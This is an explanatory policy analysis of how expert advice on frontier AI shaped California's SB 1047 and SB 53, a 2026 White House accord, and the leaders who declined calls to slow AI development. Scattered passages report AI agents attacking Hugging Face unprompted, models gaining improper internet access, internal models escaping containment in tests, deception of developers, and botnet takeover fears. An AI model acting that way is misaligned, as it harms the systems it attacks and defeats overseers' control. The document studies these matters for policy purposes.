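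Cancelling the order would not have ended government involvement either. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without a settled process, officials would get access to models through back channels, on terms set case by case, and would write hasty rules after the first serious attack. In *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), a Brazilian government adviser predicted much the same and objected that intelligence agencies were taking over work that a civilian regulator would do in public.

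Events after the June order partly support this. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that in the meantime an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to limited users for two weeks. She thinks the process relied on informal pressure, which companies probably judged easier to accept than to resist. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the result a "de facto" licensing system, the outcome Sacks had feared from a voluntary scheme. But the pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI came through other powers and before the framework was complete, so the order may not have been the cause.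 Clear published rules might have limited that pressure. They would also have let outsiders learn from the tests, as Casper and colleagues want early regulation to do.

The voluntary commitments that AI companies signed at the White House that autumn went from idea to signature even faster. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reports that Zuckerberg began thinking about them in late September, during a White House state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that he pitched the accord at the dinner and then drafted it. Trump and six company leaders signed it the following week, on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

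Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary of the one-page accord, says that besides the outside audits, the companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and to keep an internal team that checks those controls. Specialists had been recommending all of these measures for years, but the head of a company that the accord covers chose which of their recommendations to include, and he left compliance voluntary.

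## How expert advice became law in California, 2024 to 2025

California's legislature publishes each version of a bill, along with analyses by committee staff, so anyone can follow one body of expert advice on AI from a governor's request in 2024 to a statute in 2025 and see what legislators kept and cut.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. According to a later summary by legislative staff, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut a model down completely before training it, and an assessment of whether it could cause or enable severe harm before releasing it. The bill would have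 banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have kept the rules up to date. If a model killed people or damaged property, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

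AI scientists split over SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk. Myrow (2024), in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, quotes Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, who expected the bill to make money for lawyers without making AI safer. He thought the maker of a general-purpose model could hardly know what the bill required. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created the ImageNet picture database, and Meta's chief AI scientist also criticised it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, and London Breed, San Francisco's mayor, opposed it too. The legislature still passed it with strong majorities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill*.

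Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill picked out models by their size and cost. He wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security, because small specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a large model would face strict rules even when it did simple tasks. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. But he refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, which presumably meant a study of how fast models were improving and what they would soon be able to do.

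Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He had a point, because the danger of small models is an argument for a broader law. Wiener also rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked evidence, because leading AI researchers had helped write it.

### The governor's panel

When he announced the veto, Newsom said that Li and other researchers would help the state produce the missing analysis, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). This led to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley.

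Newsom could present all three as leading academics with roots in the state. AI companies also had reasons to trust them. Li had been chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, and Chayes had spent more than 20 years at Microsoft. Li had just launched a start-up, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had fought SB 1047. A call for new rules was more persuasive from someone who had opposed the last set, as with the biased advisers in the worked example on credibility.

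The same ties could have made the panel too gentle, and none of SB 1047's best-known scientific supporters was among its leads. But the leads worked with a wider group of writers and reviewers. Rishi Bommasani and Carnegie's Scott Singer were the lead writers. Deborah Raji, who had argued that licensing would suit the largest AI companies, was in the writing group, and Bengio and Arvind Narayanan reviewed the draft.

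The panel published that draft on 18 March 2025 and invited comments until 8 April. CalMatters found praise from both sides of the fight over SB 1047. A trade association for technology companies praised the panel for carefully surveying existing law. Koji Flynn-Do, whose Secure AI Project had supported SB 1047, said that there was "something for people on both sides". Jonathan Mehta Stein, of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, thought the panel was mostly telling the state to wait and see, and that this could stall bills on harms already happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, another supporter of SB 1047, called the draft progress but wanted more specific proposals. Both sides could approve of the draft partly because it committed them to little.

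The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared on 17 June. It describes more than 60 comments on the draft, at least a quarter each from academics, industry and civil society. Some commenters objected to the draft's comparison of AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, which had hidden their own research, because AI companies publish safety reports. The panel kept the comparison but added a disclaimer about the companies' motives. It also became more critical of rules based only on the computing power used in training, and added a discussion of free-speech objections to compulsory disclosure and the warnings that OpenAI and Anthropic had published that spring about their models and biological weapons.

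The panel endorsed no bill. Newsom had asked it where AI was heading, but it did not really deliver that analysis. It took its account of the technology from the *International AI Safety Report*, including the experts' disagreement over how fast AI would improve, and argued that the state should therefore make companies produce better evidence. In an index that Bommasani and others compile, major developers had scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society.

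### From report to statute

Wiener had introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, in January 2025. It protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. SB 1047 had included both provisions. The Senate passed SB 53 on 28 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). On 9 July, three weeks after the panel's final report, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he would turn the bill into a transparency law for the largest AI companies, based on the panel's recommendations.

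A week later the Assembly's privacy committee added a requirement for outside audits from 2030. Amendments on 5 September removed the audits and narrowed much of the rest of the bill. The Assembly passed it on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 29 votes to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

The table compares the panel's recommendations with the September text. Its description of that text comes from a second staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), dated 11 September.

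| The panel's advice | SB 53 as signed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices, security practices and the results of tests before release | Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments | Adopted |
| Disclose where training data comes from and how people use the models | No such duty, though a 2024 law covers some training data | Left out |
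| Have independent outsiders assess risks | Large developers must say how far they used outsiders, but need not use any | Weakened |
| Protect independent researchers who test models from bans and lawsuits | No such protection | Left out |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law, and decide whether to include contractors | Covers reports of catastrophic danger, but only from employees whose job is to deal with the risk of serious incidents | Weakened |
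| Set up incident reporting that is compulsory for developers and voluntary for others | Developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and the public may report too | Adopted |
| Do not rely on computing power alone, and avoid general measures of company size | 10²⁶ operations brings a developer under the law, and revenue above $500 million brings heavier duties | Left out |
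| Be able to update thresholds and replace the measures behind them | A state department recommends changes each year, but only the legislature can make them | Weakened |

Incident reporting is narrower than the table suggests. A developer has to report the theft of a frontier model only if it leads to death or injury. The panel had advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms, so legislators could claim to be following its advice. But the panel also valued incident reporting for revealing unexpected dangers, and the state will miss many early warnings if most reports concern harm that has already happened. One useful exception is that developers must report a model that deceives them, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

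The audit requirement came from the panel's argument for outside assessment. Committee staff compared companies that judge their own safety to students who grade their own exams. Staff also accepted commenters' point to the panel that few qualified auditors existed, so the requirement would not have started until 2030. In September, staff listed its removal among the changes made in response to opponents.

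Both sides quoted the panel on thresholds. Staff cited its warning about computing power when they added a revenue test in July. They took the $100 million figure from Anthropic, which had proposed it that month. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted the panel's warning against thresholds based on company size, since small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. But the panel had also accepted that a revenue test might suit a law meant to spare start-ups. Legislators kept the test and raised the threshold to $500 million.

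In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying. The two committee analyses support this, because the first reprints a letter from the Chamber and several technology trade groups, and many of the letter's requests appear in the second.

| Request in July | Text in September |
|---|---|
| Do not count contractors as employees in the whistleblower rules | Contractors removed |
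| Let developers use their existing model documents as transparency reports | Allowed |
| Leave out risks from information that is already public | Left out |
| Do not let the attorney general redefine which companies the law covers | Power removed |
| Do not punish false statements made without intent | Exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Drop the test of company size | Refused |
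| Give companies 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty | Refused |

The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Some of these changes may have had other causes, since others were also lobbying and staff had their own doubts about parts of the text. But so many matches on particular points would be hard to explain by coincidence. Contractors' loss of protection matters because companies often hire outsiders to look for flaws by attacking their models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that the late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

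### What the report caused

The strongest evidence that the panel influenced SB 53 is the bill's wording. Six of the findings that opened the July bill repeat sentences from the panel's report almost word for word. The borrowing extended to its instructions to the attorney general, who had to consider three things when redefining which companies the bill covered: how early a company could tell that it was covered, how simple this was to determine, and whether outsiders could check. The panel had set out the same three considerations for choosing a threshold.

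The drafters copied the panel's report selectively. The panel had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". The July bill repeats the sentence but lists only whistleblower protections and information sharing. Wiener's text omitted third-party evaluation, the committee restored it as audits, and the September amendments removed it again. The panel's report argued for third-party evaluation but did not win it enough support to stay in the bill.

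There is good evidence that a law similar to SB 53 was coming even without the panel, although the bill borrowed some of the panel's words. SB 1047 had already required written safety plans. Several companies had promised to publish such plans at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and in September 2025 Senator Scott Wiener said in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would formalise what it and many of its rivals already did. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025 without such a panel, and with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. The parts of the panel's advice that survived best were close to existing practice, much as American cities kept new wording for letters they already sent.

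Another possibility is that the panel mainly gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign SB 53 after his recent veto of SB 1047. He had vetoed SB 1047 largely because it selected models by size and cost, but SB 53 selects them by computing power and company revenue, and takes no more account of whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. If those objections had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. It seems more likely that he objected to the heavier parts of SB 1047, such as the ban on releasing risky models, the new state board and the penalties for harm, all of which Wiener dropped.

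Supporters used the panel in this way. Anthropic told legislators that the bill was consistent with the direction set by Newsom and his experts. The Chamber and its allies, who opposed the bill, asked for one "better aligned with the final findings" of the panel. Both sides now had to argue about whether the bill matched the panel's work, even where their goals had not changed.

By June 2025, President Trump's spending bill contained a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws. Newsom's office released the panel's report under the headline *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (California Governor's Office, 2025), which suggests that Newsom saw political value in opposing Trump on AI. When he signed SB 53, he stressed the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

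Between the veto and the signature, the bill became milder, the panel published its report and Trump returned to office. A single case is not enough to separate the effects of these changes, and only records from Newsom's office could show how much he relied on the panel. The panel probably affected the law's timing and its supporters' arguments for it more than its main content, because Wiener had been trying to make developers write safety plans since early 2024. The panel's clearest contribution to the content was in details, such as the July criteria for thresholds, but even this would be more than most expert reports achieve.

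### The law in late 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Before it passed, the House approved the moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, which could have blocked it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July, two weeks after the panel reported. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot itself overturn a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 also lets the state accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least as strict.

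California was still carrying out the law in November 2026. By then, New York and Illinois had also enacted laws on frontier models that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In late September, as AI companies' leaders signed the White House accord, Newsom was deciding on another batch of state AI bills, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

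Panel members Cuéllar and Singer later worked with 11 others on *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report on how to implement SB 53. It argues that California's choices will affect how AI is regulated elsewhere. On 18 November the state published new recommendations for AI safety legislation. According to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026), they include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. These recommendations are closer to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, than to SB 53, the disclosure law he signed.

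## Why decision-makers decline advice they have heard

Gavin Newsom published his reasons for vetoing SB 1047, but it is still hard to tell which of them led to the veto. Most decision-makers who turn down advice on AI never explain why in writing, so advisers have to infer the reason from what the decision-makers say and do afterwards.

### Four reasons for refusal

Decision-makers may decline advice because they do not understand it, do not believe it, or care more about another goal. They may also agree with it fully but lack the power or allies to act.

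| Reason | What an observer would see | What might change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does not understand | She restates the advice wrongly or answers a different point | A clear explanation from someone she trusts |
| Does not believe | She restates it correctly, then disputes the evidence or the adviser's motives | Better evidence, or an adviser with less at stake |
| Puts other goals first | She names a cost, and accepts the parts of the advice that do not carry it | A version that costs less or serves her goal |
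| Lacks power or allies | She drafts or sponsors the measure, and somebody else stops it | More allies, or a different decision-maker |

A simple calculation separates these reasons. If a decision-maker thinks a harm of size L has probability p, and that a measure would remove a share r of that probability but set back her other goals by C, she should adopt it when p × r × L is larger than C. Someone who doesn't believe the warning puts p near zero. Someone who thinks the measure wouldn't work puts r near zero. Competing goals make C large. An official without power may be unable to act even when p × r × L is larger than C, and one who has misunderstood the advice is estimating these values for the wrong harm.

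When the harm is human extinction, L is so large that an economic cost could hardly outweigh it unless p or r is tiny. Someone who claims to believe there is a 10% chance of extinction but puts growth first probably doesn't believe it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney similarly held that the government had to act on even a remote risk of nuclear terrorism. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, contrast his "1 percent doctrine" with Washington's calm about AI. But this reasoning can justify almost any measure against almost any feared disaster, so a sensible official may distrust it.

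Decision-makers often have several reasons for declining advice, and may give the most convenient one in public. An official who agrees with a warning but can't act on it may find it easier to call the warning exaggerated.

### The warnings of summer 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later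 and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By September, Sanger and Volz were describing the letter as a call for the industry to slow down.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 150 million views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), supported much of what Coxon said. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

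In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and asked for the government's help with international coordination.

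When a reporter asked President Trump on 10 September whether he had any concerns about human extinction, he said he had none but was worried about the country's position "if we don't win AI". On 14 September he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He compared it to climate change, which he also calls a hoax, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

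### Why the president refused

Some of Trump's answers suggest that he did not understand the warning. He told one reporter that there would always be something to stop a dangerous AI, such as "a little gear". This did not address Coxon's argument that nobody could simply unplug a system that had copied itself to other computers. A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that it was unclear whether the president understood the technology. But the source belonged to an industry that had failed to persuade him, and an offhand remark to a reporter is weak evidence of what he understood.

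The evidence for disbelief is stronger. Besides calling the danger a hoax, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". A warning that goes against the speaker's own interest normally deserves extra weight, but Trump treated the cost to the companies as a reason for suspicion. That suspicion makes sense only if the companies expected to gain in some other way. David Sacks questioned whether their motives were purely altruistic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Sacks and Karpf drew opposite conclusions from this. Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if they wished, while Karpf doubted that anyone should let them police themselves.

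Trump's argument about China is mostly a claim about r, how much a slowdown would reduce the danger. If the United States slowed down and China did not, the slowdown would remove little of the danger and might add another. Someone who takes extinction seriously can hold this view, so the argument doesn't reveal whether Trump does. Amodei shares part of the worry. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China so that a slowdown would not let Beijing overtake the United States.

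The measures Trump accepted are better evidence than his posts. In June he signed the order on testing new models, and on 29 September he signed the accord with company leaders on monitoring, audits and board oversight. By signing the accord, he also accepted that writing these measures into law might eventually make sense, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

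| What the advisers asked for | What had happened by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators with employee-like access in every frontier company, which governments would require | The accord promises an outside auditor, but voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in on their own terms |
| Common limits on the pace of AI progress, with government help | None. The companies agreed to meet regularly about safety standards |
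| Coordination with China | The White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents |
| Support for developing the tools to slow down | Not among the accord's measures |

The advice that would have slowed American companies failed, and the rest was adopted in a milder form. A decision-maker who puts winning the race first would make this choice, as would one who thinks the danger is imaginary and wants to reassure voters. Both descriptions probably fit Trump. He had also heard the case in person. He met Altman in Dallas in the week of Coxon's post and had dinner with Amodei on 27 September, according to Huo's *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*. Two days after the dinner, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

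### Divided officials and a divided Congress

Some people below the president seem to have agreed with the warnings but lacked the power to act. Michael Garcia, who left the federal cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that officials feared "getting ahead of the president". He had seen technology executives call Trump about a possible new policy, which was then changed or dropped. He thought this discouraged officials from developing policies at all. If so, the calls had more influence than the number of policies they stopped would suggest.

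The Los Angeles Times' industry source said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most worried about an unchecked acceleration in AI. Yet Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* reports that Bessent criticised the AI leaders' warnings as alarmist and unhelpful in an interview published on 3 October. He may have changed his mind or fallen into line with the president. The source may also have overstated his concern, or he may fear attacks on banks much more than extinction, which would fit his part in the response to Mythos.

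Other officials had different reasons to resist. On 15 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, discussed safety with Anthropic's Tom Brown. Michael had publicly rejected Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone, and Lutnick wanted to counter bad news about AI before the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. The Pentagon had also blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over military use of its models, and the company was suing, so the officials were getting advice about extinction from their opponent in court.

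In early October Trump assigned the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to assess the risks. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described its task as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Its members include Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with Michael as a vice chair and Sacks as an outside participant. Its charter leaves managing risks mainly to industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Clayton had already said in a television interview that he rejected a pause. The force's report is due around the start of February 2027, unless the White House extends the deadline. It could well recommend better reporting of AI incidents, which the charter tells the force to review, but it is very unlikely to recommend slowing down.

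Lack of understanding and lack of allies both mattered in Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who sits on several AI and cybersecurity subcommittees, said the speed of change made it hard for lawmakers to keep up. AI also affects jobs, the military and much else, so no committee is the obvious one to lead. The Frontier Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would put government auditors inside AI companies and create a federal emergency "kill switch" for AI agents. It brought together people as far apart as Senator Bernie Sanders and the Trump ally Anna Paulina Luna. But the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, opposed rushing into regulation, and House members were about to leave Washington until after the elections.

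### The case that refusal was right

Johnson argued that a hurried law would lose the race with China, according to The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’*. Sacks thought China very unlikely to join a global agreement. Clayton added that coming second is also risky, since the leading country is better placed to deal with dangers from its adversaries. This is the strongest part of the case, because a slowdown that binds only the more cautious country could leave the world less safe. However, Trump himself said that the United States led China "by a pretty good period". A long lead leaves room to slow down a little, and Amodei was asking for perhaps a year or two.

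Clayton also argued that the country already has product-liability and consumer-protection laws, and that it had promoted aviation and air safety together, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Liability law works mostly by making companies pay after the harm, which may be enough for a faulty chatbot but is little use in a catastrophe. The aviation comparison also gives his argument little support, because regulators approve an airliner before it carries passengers.

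Jensen Huang of Nvidia blamed the cybersecurity industry for stirring up the fear. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies would buy more slowly if they paced themselves, so there is the same reason to discount his opinion as Amodei's. The doubts of people with less at stake carry more weight. Fist, Khan and colleagues raise such doubts in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, whose lead authors work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They find good evidence that AI is automating AI research, but think it less clear how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. They are also not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm a badly designed rule could do. An official who shared these doubts could reasonably refuse to order a slowdown. She would have less excuse for rejecting the July letter, because its signatories asked only for preparation,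 which Fist and colleagues also support.

Sacks's advice that companies should pace themselves is weaker than it sounds. The letter's signatories wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Amodei noted that some agreements between rivals would be legally difficult without government support. Self-restraint is still possible. In late September, OpenAI paused training after its models gained improper access to the internet, and cancelled the release of its most advanced model.

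### How much pressure industry brings

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023, when the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Industry had 84 of them, civil society 12 and academics one. Google had ten. In 2025 the group put the number of lobbyists working on EU digital policy at the equivalent of 890 full-time staff, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. That figure covers all digital laws, not only those on AI.

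Access on this scale does not guarantee success, since the EU adopted binding rules anyway. Industry was also divided that autumn, when OpenAI and Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown and Nvidia and Meta opposed one.

In Washington, a few people's access to the president may matter more than the number of lobbyists. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that AI executives are among the largest donors to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. We can't tell from the donations what he would have done without them, and he disliked regulation before he had these donors. On the other side, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, estimated in 2025 that American organisations working on AI governance had about 56 full-time advocates and just over 200 researchers.

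### Research or advocacy

Green-Lowe and others who run advocacy groups want to change that ratio. They argue that political will is now the bottleneck, because governments have yet to require even measures that experts have long recommended. One such measure is screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers don't sell someone the makings of a dangerous virus. Trump's AI Action Plan mentions screening, but the government has not made it compulsory. Advocates also say that many officials have never had a serious conversation about loss of control. By one advocate's count, fewer than 1% of the 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI raised the risk of extinction, and about 7% raised loss of control more broadly. Advocates think one meeting changes little, so officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people.

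These advocates compete with research institutes for the same donors, and the Center for AI Policy closed when its money ran out. They may have noticed the problem because they work on it, but they would also benefit from the solution. Their advice is most convincing when applied to legislators, who have little time for AI and whose staff may never have met anyone who could explain it. It is less convincing when applied to Trump, who had dinner with Amodei and didn't change course.

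Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* recommends that, when officials' interests won't change, people offer proposals that reduce AI risks and also serve goals the government already has, provided they really do serve those goals. Her examples are technologies that defend against AI-enabled attacks, government teams that can monitor AI, and preparation for crises. But she wants people to make the case for AI safety and prepare for the next window at the same time, so she disagrees with the advocates less than it may appear. Whittlestone advises a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and designing such proposals is typical think tank work.

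Fist and colleagues similarly look for measures that impose low costs or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research turns out to be harmless. One of their seven areas is extending the American lead over China, which they think would buy time to manage the risks and give the United States more leverage in negotiations. Trump could accept that goal without changing his mind about extinction. The weakness of fitting advice to existing goals is that a president who wants to go faster will adopt the parts about going faster. An adviser who believes that only a slowdown would prevent disaster can't present one as part of a plan to stay ahead of China.

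Mythos is the best evidence that research still persuades. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times that the model's release "spooked the federal government". A demonstration of hacking alarmed officials within weeks, after years of argument had failed to, but it persuaded them mainly about hacking. When OpenAI's agents then broke into Hugging Face, an incident much closer to the loss of control that researchers had predicted, Trump still called the danger a hoax. The American cities that ignored strong trial results are another reason to doubt that better evidence is enough.

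Each camp's remedy addresses a different reason for declining advice. Explanation helps a legislator who doesn't understand the advice, and research may help an official who doubts the evidence, but not one who distrusts everyone presenting it. A donor choosing between them should first ask whose decision she wants to change and why that person declined the advice.

### Warnings inside the companies

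Company executives also turn down advice, some of it from their own staff. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies have models far more capable than those on sale, and had trouble containing or controlling them in tests. Some employees expect to fix these problems, while others want training to stop. Staff were also debating whether their companies should use future models only internally. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that keeping a model in-house does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

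Anthropic has a good point, because an internal model can still break out of a test, and it can help to build a stronger successor without the public knowing it exists. Joe Benton, who resigned from Anthropic's alignment team shortly before Coxon's post, warned that a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside finding out. But this is at least as strong a reason not to train such models as it is to release them.

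These executives had heard the advice, and several had signed the July letter. Competition explains much of their reluctance. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described AI developers as agreeing that they might soon need to slow down, though no company could afford to do so alone. In terms of the arithmetic, a company that stops alone bears the whole cost C and removes only a small share r of the danger, because its rivals carry on. That is why Amodei asked for limits on everyone.

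Amodei disagrees with the staff's strongest claims, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He believes that careful companies can build AI safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for frontier development. Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these rules voluntarily. Amodei argues that its example pushes other companies to adopt better practices, partly because job candidates tell rivals why they chose Anthropic.

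Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic's standards are still badly inadequate, and that by racing to build superintelligence it encourages others to race too. He accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Employees who think the evidence already supports that conclusion can argue with him, resign or go public, as Coxon did, but they don't decide whether the company stops.
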